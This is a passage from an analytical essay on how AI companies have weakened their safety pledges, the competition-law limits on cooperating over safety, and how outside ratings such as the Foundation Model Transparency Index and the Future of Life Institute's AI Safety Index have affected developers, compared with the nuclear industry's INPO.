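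The companies have a serious argument that if one developer stops while the others continue, it loses customers and influence, and the public may be no safer. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the largest developers, argues that fixed thresholds could put a company at a disadvantage when its competitors proceed with weaker safeguards. Anthropic published a long explanation of its change, which Stelling and colleagues contrast with revisions at Google DeepMind and xAI that came without a clear justification.

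The Future of Life Institute's reviewers were unpersuaded. They accused the companies of moving the goalposts and said that this had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". One reviewer, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, said that companies were now planning to release systems even if doing so was demonstrably unsafe. His claim goes further than the clauses, which allow companies to weaken safeguards but don't commit them to doing so. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that several reviewers share the institute's concerns about advanced AI. But the main complaint doesn't depend on their views, because anyone can compare the old and new policies.

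Stelling and colleagues explain how clauses of this kind can weaken a whole industry's standards. When one company lowers its safeguards, it also lowers the baseline the others measure themselves against. If each company may release a model up to 5 percent riskier than the riskiest one available, then after 15 releases at that limit the newest model is more than twice as risky as the first, even though every company followed its policy and added only a little risk. Real clauses leave more to judgement than this invented rule, and a company may choose not to use the clause it has written.

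Many agreements between rivals last because their promises are conditional, with each side keeping its word only while the other does. A company may hesitate to cut corners if it knows that its competitors will immediately follow and cancel its advantage. But the same knowledge removes its fear of standing out as careless. The clauses that Stelling and colleagues quote let a company do less when its rivals do less, but none requires it to do more when they do more.

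A relative ranking hardly changes when competing firms retreat together. In the July 2026 index, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind kept the top three places and Meta rose from sixth to fourth, partly because of a more detailed framework, although all four had backed away from their promises to pause.

### Agreement, imitation or the same pressure

The German carmakers admitted to an agreement, but no public evidence shows that AI companies have made one. Companies that agree to weaken a standard are unlikely to say so in a published policy, so the AI companies' frameworks probably wouldn't reveal an agreement. Evidence like Daimler's disclosure or the American grand jury's files could show whether one exists.

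AI companies may be imitating each other. They can read each other's frameworks on the day they come out, and once one company has said that its safeguards depend on what its rivals do, the next can say so with less damage to its reputation. But similar wording would not be enough to show imitation. Researchers would need evidence that a company discussed a rival's clause before writing its own, or that the clauses spread in an order that would be hard to explain if each company had decided separately.

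The companies may also have reacted separately to the same pressures, of which competition is only one. A California law now allows fines of up to $1 million each time a large developer violates its own framework, which gives lawyers a good reason to remove any promise the company might break. This might help explain changes unrelated to competitors. Between February and August 2025, for example, xAI replaced "would" with "may" throughout its framework and dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. Companies may also have learned that some early promises were badly designed.

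The published record shows that several companies weakened their commitments and that some made their rivals' conduct a formal reason for doing so, but it cannot show whether they copied each other. That question matters to a court, but the public is left with weaker commitments either way. The students at Tilburg learned to collude by watching each other, and AI companies have gone further by announcing in advance how they might respond to a rival's weaker safeguards.

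### What competition law allows

American and European competition law restricts agreements between firms, but generally doesn't stop firms from making the same decision separately. Clauses that depend on what competitors do are therefore hard to challenge as long as each company writes its own, but companies need legal advice before jointly promising to be careful.

Competition law still allows joint work on safety. Reed Smith's *EC imposes 875 million cartel fine on car manufacturers* (2021) lists the ways the German carmakers cooperated legally. They standardised the filler neck of the AdBlue tank, discussed the fluid's quality and developed a software platform for dosing it. This work made the technology easier to use without limiting how well any company could clean its exhaust. By analogy, AI companies could probably build a shared test for dangerous abilities or exchange methods for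 catching attackers. They would be in legal trouble if they agreed that nobody would run more than the shared test.

The American settlement put similar limits on cooperation. In 1981 the Justice Department agreed to let it lapse, but the judge set that agreement aside in *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States, Inc* (1981) because the department had not followed the required procedure. The court's *Modified Final Judgment* (1982) then kept the main prohibitions for another five years. The carmakers could do research together and file joint statements with regulators, but they could not agree to delay a pollution device or to refrain from making individual statements, so any one of them was free to tell a regulator that a tougher rule was feasible.

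An agreement among AI companies to pause is harder to classify, because it raises safety by restricting output. Good intentions are a weak defence for such an agreement. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' society that had banned competitive bidding. The society said low prices would lead to dangerous buildings, but the court held that antitrust law does not let competitors argue that competition itself is unsafe. A pause with clear limits might fare better in court than the bidding ban did, but a company's lawyers could not promise that.

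The White House accord does not remove this risk, because a voluntary accord cannot exempt its signatories from antitrust law. Federal officials seem unlikely to sue over meetings that the president encouraged, but states and private parties can also sue, as many tried to do over car exhaust. The 1982 judgment let the carmakers carry out any agreement that the Justice Department had approved in writing. AI companies could ask for similar approval of a joint safety rule, and the government could then check that the rule set a minimum and not a maximum.

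### Keeping the standard out of the competitors' hands

Absolute grades are the simplest protection against firms weakening a standard together, because firms lose marks for carelessness even when their competitors are just as careless. Stelling and colleagues score AI companies against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. AI companies cannot change these criteria by weakening their own policies, and xAI and Google DeepMind both lost marks on the terms they had made vaguer. But an absolute grade is only as good as the standard behind it, and the oil companies' own lobbyist wrote their fixed standards.

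Outsiders therefore need to control the standard, though they can still learn from the industry's experts. The Deepwater Horizon commission wanted its proposed safety institute to take account of the petroleum institute's standards but to measure companies against the best practice in the world. Looking abroad and beyond the largest companies helps because it is harder for a wider group to weaken the standard together. According to the American suit, devices from outside the car industry undermined the carmakers' claim that cleaner exhaust was impossible in 1966.

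The same approach works on AI companies' policies. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the highest-scoring company is not among the five that Stelling and colleagues regard as leading in AI capability. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54 percent, while the median company scores 18 percent. If a company calls one of these practices impractical, a rater can point out that another company has already promised to adopt it. But this reply is weaker than it looks, because a company with less powerful models can make ambitious promises that it may never have to keep.

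Published reasons make a retreat easier to judge. Stelling and colleagues recommend a log that explains each change, so that outsiders can tell whether a company has learned something or lowered its standard. An explanation does not prevent a retreat, as Anthropic showed when it explained itself at length and still dropped its pledge, but it gives critics a claim to test. A company that says its rivals' weak safeguards justify its own should have to name the rivals and the safeguards, so that an outside assessor can check whether the comparison is true.

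## What rankings have done to AI companies since 2023

Outsiders have been scoring AI companies since October 2023, and four of the schemes cover whole companies rather than single models. A team of university researchers scores how much the companies disclose. Wang and colleagues (2025) scored companies on whether they had kept the promises they made to the White House in 2023. SaferAI scores frontier safety frameworks, and the Future of Life Institute grades safety practices as a whole. All four depend heavily on what companies publish or say about themselves, so a company can often raise its score by explaining more without changing its practices.

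### A hundred questions about openness

The oldest of the four is the Foundation Model Transparency Index. A foundation model is a large general-purpose AI model, such as the one behind ChatGPT. The index consists of 100 yes-or-no questions about each company's flagship model, worth one point each. The questions cover what went into the model, the model itself, and how people use it. One question in the first group is whether the company discloses the wages of the people who prepare its training data. The index measures openness, not safety, so a company could earn points by frankly describing a dangerous model.

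| | October 2023 | May 2024 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies scored | 10 | 14 | 13 |
| Who gathered the answers | The researchers | The companies | Seven companies, and the researchers for the other six |
| Questions | The original 100 | The same 100 | 9 unchanged, 36 adapted, 55 new |
| Average score | 37 | 58 | 40.7 |
| Highest score | 54 | 85 | 95 |

The averages are not like for like, because the researchers changed how they gathered information in 2024 and what they asked in 2025.

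*The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) reported the rise to 58. Companies revealed new information on an average of 16.6 questions each, and several said for the first time how much computing power they had used to train their models. But the researchers changed their method. In 2023 they searched the web for answers, and in 2024 they asked companies to send reports. Companies know where their own information is, so this change would have raised scores even if nobody had disclosed anything new.

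Three companies put forward the same model both times. OpenAI gained 1 point, Meta gained 6, and AI21 Labs, an Israeli startup, gained 50 to reach 75. About half of AI21's 75 points came from new information, so perhaps three-quarters of its gain came from disclosing more, and the rest from pointing the researchers to information that was already public.

Bommasani and colleagues say only that the index "likely contributes" to such improvements, since companies rarely explain why they change. They also describe an earlier case with something closer to a control group. An audit in 2017 found that face-recognition systems from IBM, Microsoft and Megvii worked much better for some demographic groups than for others. A year later, Raji and Buolamwini tested those three systems again and added systems from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered. The three companies named in the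 first audit had narrowed their gaps considerably, while Amazon and Kairos had gaps about as large as those the first three had started with.

Five companies are a small sample, but all five sold similar products in the same year, so being named seems to have made a difference. The companies could also meet the audit's demand fairly easily. Anyone could measure the error rates, and a more accurate product is worth having anyway. But a company that describes its training data may be helping its rivals, or the authors suing it for copyright infringement.

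### Why the average fell in 2025

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes the fall in the average score from 58 to about 41 as a reversal of the previous year's progress. Most of the fall comes from a change in which companies were scored. The nine companies in both editions fell by only about 6 points on average, from 55 to 49. The four newcomers, DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney, averaged 21.5, and two of the three highest scorers of 2024 were absent.

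Even the 6 points are hard to interpret, because the researchers had made many questions stricter. A company used to earn a point for describing several things its model could do, however vaguely. Now it has to list the abilities it deliberately trained for. Yet Writer rose from 56 to 72 and IBM from 64 to 95, so a company could do well on the new questions if it wanted to. (Almost all of IBM's answers followed the format of the sample answers that the researchers had supplied, which is good exam technique and also what sample answers are for.)

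Three companies' scores fell sharply. Mistral, a French developer, dropped from 55 to 18, Meta from 60 to 31 and OpenAI from 49 to 35. Mistral's fall is the least informative because it had stopped sending a report, so the researchers had to find its answers themselves. Companies in that position averaged 25 points, against 54 for those that wrote their own reports. Some of that gap reflects how open the companies already were, because those that wrote reports also scored higher, by 4.6 points to 3.5, on six questions that anyone could answer from a company's public products. Mistral had also changed its flagship from a model that anyone could download to one that it did not release for download.

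Meta and OpenAI both wrote their own reports, so they don't have this excuse. Meta released its Llama 4 model without a technical report and stopped disclosing how many chips it had used. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as the provider of its computing power in 2024 but left that question unanswered in 2025, even though the answer was already well known. Both companies disclosed less on these points, regardless of what happened to the rest of the questions.

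Companies also became less willing to take part. In 2024, 14 of the 19 companies that the researchers approached sent a report, but in 2025 only 7 of 23 did. Wan and colleagues say that one company declined because it did not consider itself an AI developer and another because its team was too busy. Companies gained an average of almost 10 points by discussing their first scores with the researchers, so more would presumably have taken part if low scores had been doing them serious damage.

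### Five companies in the middle of the table

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all belong to the industry's Frontier Model Forum. In 2025 all five scored between 31 and 46. Wan and colleagues place them in the exact middle of the ranking and suggest that a big company wants to avoid an embarrassingly low rank but gains little from a high one.

The earlier editions fit this idea quite well. In 2023 Amazon had the lowest score, 12, and Meta had the highest, 54. Amazon has since moved up from the bottom and Meta has moved down from the top. The gap between the best and worst of the five companies shrank from 42 points to 19 and then to 15.

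The paper is slightly wrong about where the middle is, though. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gives DeepSeek 32 points, one more than Meta, so Meta ranks ninth out of 13. The five are in the middle partly because of the newcomers. Among the nine companies scored in both years, OpenAI came seventh and Meta eighth. When Meta's staff prepared their answers in May and June 2025, they could hardly have counted on xAI and Midjourney coming last.

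The five companies could also have received similar scores without caring about their rank. They say little about data and computing power, the topics that would most interest rivals and copyright lawyers, and they have the staff to write detailed rules for users, which earn points elsewhere in the index. Anthropic scored highest of the five without sending a report, although it responded to the researchers' first draft. Wan and colleagues know of no evidence that the forum coordinates what its members disclose.

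A high score does seem to benefit some companies commercially. The top three, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, sell mainly to other businesses. Together with Amazon, the only other company that does so, they averaged 68, compared with 30 for companies that sell to both businesses and consumers. A business that builds a product on somebody else's model takes on some of the model's risks, so it has reason to ask about them. IBM advertises its models on this basis. But Amazon scored only 39, so business customers do not always insist on a high score.

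### Promises and frameworks

In 2023 AI companies made voluntary commitments to the White House, including one to protect their models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. Wang and colleagues looked for public evidence that 16 companies had kept these commitments, and found the least for protecting weights. By the end of 2024, 11 of the 16 had published nothing about how they did this.

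A year later, Wan and colleagues found that 8 of the 13 companies they studied described such measures. The two studies covered different companies and set different standards, so the figures don't show a trend. But some of the descriptions were new, and companies had written them for the index. This is about the clearest example of a rating getting AI companies to act, even if they only described their security measures.

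SaferAI's scores for frontier safety frameworks are low, with a median of 18 percent. The Future of Life Institute also rates the frameworks poorly, but it uses SaferAI's list of criteria and some of its evidence, so the two assessments are not fully independent. The institute's own reviewers assign the grades, and they gave xAI a D for its published framework. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, two Chinese companies, have no framework, and each got a D-, partly for having dedicated safety teams. The small difference between these grades would give a company little reason to write a weak framework rather than none.

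### How six grades become one

The institute's *AI Safety Index* has the widest scope of the four schemes. For the July 2026 edition, its staff collected evidence on 37 questions in six areas and sent it to seven outside experts. Each expert graded the areas they knew best against a fixed scale. In governance, for example, an A requires clear and enforceable accountability at every level, and an F means no credible system. The experts decided how much weight to give each question. The institute averaged their grades within each area, then averaged the six area grades.

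Anthropic's result shows how this works.

| Area | Grade | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ | 2.3 |
| Current harms | B- | 2.7 |
| Safety frameworks | B- | 2.7 |
| Existential safety | D+ | 1.3 |
| Governance and accountability | B | 3.0 |
| Information sharing | B+ | 3.3 |
| Average | C+ | 2.55 |

The institute's own figure is 2.66, presumably because it averages the exact scores, whereas the letters round them down.

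Every area counts equally, so a good mark in one can make up for a bad mark in another. Existential safety covers whether a company has a credible plan for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. The experts gave Anthropic a D+ for existential safety and a B+ for sharing information. Without existential safety, Anthropic's average would be 2.8, a B-. A reader who cares only about controlling very powerful AI can use the D+ and ignore the average. The information-sharing area also includes a question on whether the company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence, which is more a political position than a safety practice.

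The next table gives the overall grades in all four editions.

| Company | 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ | C+ | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | D+ | C | C+ | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | C- | C | C (2.01) |
| Meta | F | D | D | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | D | F | D | D- (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | D- | D- (0.87) |
| xAI | D- | D | D | F (0.65) |
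| DeepSeek | – | F | D | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | – | – | – | F (0.33) |

The three leaders' grades rose during the first year and have barely changed since. Meta has gone from an F to a D+. No company has scored above a C+. Small changes in these grades mean very little. OpenAI missed a C+ in July 2026 by 0.02 points, and the institute's report lists OpenAI's grade as a C in the table and a C+ in the text. DeepSeek went from an F to a D and back to an F within a year, which suggests that the grades are noisy near the bottom.

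The institute had also added two questions since December, about how companies respond to serious incidents and about military use of their models. Some of the decline since then may therefore reflect existing conduct being assessed for the first time. xAI, whose Grok chatbot had reportedly produced sexualised images of people including children, got an F for current harms.

Much of the evidence comes from the companies. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot independently verify what they say and has to assume that official reports are truthful. It also cannot always distinguish a company with poor safety practices from one that has good practices but doesn't disclose them. To fill some of the gaps, it sent each company a 35-question survey in April 2026. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered, but Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not. xAI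 had not missed a survey since the first edition.

One of the 37 questions is whether the company answered the survey, and its answers are evidence for other questions, so a company that doesn't respond loses marks. xAI fell from fourth place to seventh in the edition whose survey it ignored, though reviewers had many other complaints about it, and not responding may explain only a little of the fall. xAI evidently thought either that the marks weren't worth a few hours of legal work or that honest answers would have hurt it more than not responding.

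The index gets press attention. *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (2026), a report by the news agency AFP published in Digital Journal, covered the July results, and the institute lists dozens of newspaper and magazine stories about earlier editions. But the AFP headline was about the whole industry. When the best grade is a C+, bad news about one company easily becomes bad news about all of them, so no chief executive has to answer for it alone.

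### Whether companies followed the advice on whistleblowing

The institute tells each company how to improve its grade, so it should be possible to check which companies followed the advice. Whistleblowing policies are a good test, because publishing one is easy and anyone can check whether a company has done it. In the July 2025 edition, the institute urged Anthropic and Google DeepMind, among others, to publish their full policies, as OpenAI had already done.

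By June 2026 Anthropic had followed the advice to publish its policy, but Google DeepMind had not. Meta had not published its policy either, though it and Google DeepMind both described theirs in the survey. OpenAI's policy dates from October 2024, before the first edition of the index, so the index cannot have prompted it. Earlier that year, OpenAI had been in a public row over agreements that discouraged departing staff from criticising it.

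Anthropic is therefore the only possible success among the large developers, and a new law makes even that uncertain. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, protects employees who report catastrophic risks. It requires large developers to give staff an anonymous way to raise concerns and to send them monthly updates on the investigation. OpenAI revised its policy that month, and Anthropic revised its own in February and March.

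The law explains why a company would have such a policy better than it explains why Anthropic published its own, since Google DeepMind and Meta face the same law and kept theirs private. Anthropic recruits people partly on its reputation for responsibility, so it may have cared more than they did about earning an easy point in the rankings that OpenAI already had.

Meta's plans look more like a response to California's SB 53. Meta told the institute that it was developing a way for staff to report catastrophic risks that pose a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety", a phrase that also appears in SB 53. An outside rater might have persuaded Meta to write a policy, but would not have led it to use the law's wording.

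The institute also scored the quality of the policies on 29 criteria, taken mostly from international standards. Anthropic averaged 5.7 out of 10, Google 5.6, OpenAI 5.4, Meta 4.7 and xAI 1.0. Google's unpublished policy scored higher than OpenAI's published one, based on Google's own description of it. None of the nine companies earned any points for checking whether a whistleblower suffers retaliation in the year after an investigation.

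A policy is also weak evidence of how a company treats people who speak up. While Meta was earning a respectable score, it was enforcing an agreement that bars Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director at the company, from disparaging it or promoting her memoir. She faces a $50,000 penalty for each breach. The institute's experts took this into account and gave Meta a D+ for governance, which favours using human judges instead of a checklist.

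### Laws, incidents and competitors

Most of the improvements that raters might claim credit for came as governments were adopting new AI laws. California's SB 53 requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, and New York's RAISE Act requires a report within 72 hours. Illinois has passed a law calling for independent audits. The European Union's AI Act applies to any company that offers its models there, and companies can sign a code of practice to show how they will comply. EU regulators could begin imposing penalties on developers of general-purpose models in August 2026.

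The Future of Life Institute itself says that five companies published or updated fuller safety frameworks as these deadlines approached. Anthropic has a separate compliance framework that refers to the Californian and European laws. Google added harmful manipulation to the dangers in its framework, and Wan and colleagues point out that the European code also lists it.

Companies' responses to requests that only the raters make help separate the raters' influence from the law's. The institute has repeatedly asked for numerical danger thresholds, but companies still rarely provide them. None of the nine companies ran a controlled trial of how much its flagship model would help somebody cause harm. The institute also wants companies to keep their promises to pause, but several have weakened those promises. Companies have made changes that both raters and legislators want, but mostly not those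 that only raters want. This is a rough test, because legislators may choose the demands that companies find easiest to accept.

One possible exception is Meta's promise to publish a description of how it intends its models to behave, including whether they should accept being shut down. The European code asks for such a description, but Meta refused to sign the code. Anthropic and OpenAI had already published their descriptions, and the institute gives credit for them. Meta may have wanted a better grade, or it may simply have copied its rivals. By June 2026 it had not published the description.

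Laws and codes have limits too. Mistral signed the European code in full and promised at the 2024 Seoul summit to publish a safety framework, but it has not published one and came last in the July 2026 index. In the 2025 transparency index, companies that signed the code, including xAI, which signed only part of it, scored an average of 11 points higher than those that did not. The code cannot have caused this gap, because it appeared when the researchers were already halfway through their work. Companies that were already more open were probably more willing to sign.

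Disclosures about training data will be a better test of European law. The AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of what they trained on, and the transparency index matches some of its questions to the official template for that summary. If scores on those questions rise in the next edition, the law will deserve most of the credit.

Some changes followed embarrassing incidents. In May 2025, Grok made racially charged statements after what xAI called an unauthorised change to its system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before each conversation. xAI responded by publishing its prompts and promising to keep them up to date. The incident is a far better explanation for this than the rankings, because xAI acted before the institute's second edition and did not readily do what raters asked. As of June 2026, though, xAI had not updated the published prompts since December.

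Competition mostly discourages openness. In Anthropic's 2025 entry, the answer to 27 of the 100 transparency questions was that the information was proprietary and that disclosing it would harm the company's competitive position. Google argued that even the amount of computing power behind a model could help rivals work out how it was built. Most of the large developers evidently decided that a better rating was not worth revealing their secrets.

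The biggest change since the July index is that Anthropic and OpenAI have let in outside assessors. The timing suggests the index may have contributed, since the institute's experts had criticised Anthropic for having no independent audit. But the institute formally recommended audits to Google DeepMind and Meta, not to Anthropic or OpenAI. If the index had prompted the change, Google DeepMind and Meta would probably have moved first.

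Nobody has yet studied these indices by comparing newly rated companies with unrated ones, as Chatterji and Toffel did for environmental ratings. Such a comparison is difficult because raters cover nearly every leading developer, just as INPO included every American nuclear operator from the start. Mistral entered the institute's index only in July 2026, which offers a small chance to see the effect of a first bad grade.

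### AI companies and nuclear operators

People who want an INPO for AI are asking whether AI developers resemble the nuclear utilities of 1979. The resemblance is weakest in how much one company's failure threatens the others, because AI has not had an accident like Three Mile Island. Families have sued OpenAI and Google over suicides they blame on chatbots, but each lawsuit threatens the company it names. A scandal at xAI may even send customers to its rivals.

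Governments could change this by treating developers alike. In June 2026, days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend it on national-security grounds. Similar restrictions later affected OpenAI's newest model. Developers now know that alarm about one company's product can spread to another's. But the government was reacting to what the models could do, not to how careless a company had been, so the episode gave companies little reason to inspect their competitors' safety practices.

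Insurance was one of INPO's strongest means of influence, but as far as the public record shows, no insurer uses any of the four schemes to set an AI developer's premium. Tougher liability law might create demand for such ratings. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm its product causes even if it took reasonable care. *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies* (Kahn, 2026) reports growing interest in applying this rule to AI, but warns that it might not work, could hold back open-source AI and might push developers into competing with their own customers. A developer facing such claims would want insurance, and its insurer would want to know how careful it was, but insurers would probably find the present indices too crude to set prices.

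Nuclear inspectors also had better data than AI raters do. An automatic shutdown means the same thing at every plant, so operators could watch the count fall. AI raters have news reports of failures and benchmark scores, which the institute advises readers to treat as a minimum. The new incident-reporting laws could eventually provide a measure closer to the shutdown count. California and New York both define four kinds of critical incident, including a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes catastrophe more likely. However, these reports go to the government, and a company that looks harder for deception will find more to report.

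The small number of companies ought to help. The institute's index covers nine, few enough for their chief executives to meet privately and hear each other's grades, as nuclear executives do. Members of the Frontier Model Forum have already agreed to share information about threats, weaknesses and worrying new abilities. In February 2026 the Forum said that members had shared such information, but it didn't say who had shared what.

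Unlike the utilities, though, these companies compete directly for customers and staff, and they answer to governments in the United States, China and Europe that do not trust one another. The forum also lacks the lowest-graded companies. Of the nine companies in the institute's index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta are represented in the forum, and they took the top four places. INPO could put pressure on the worst-run plant in the country because its owner was a member, but all three companies with an F are outside the forum.
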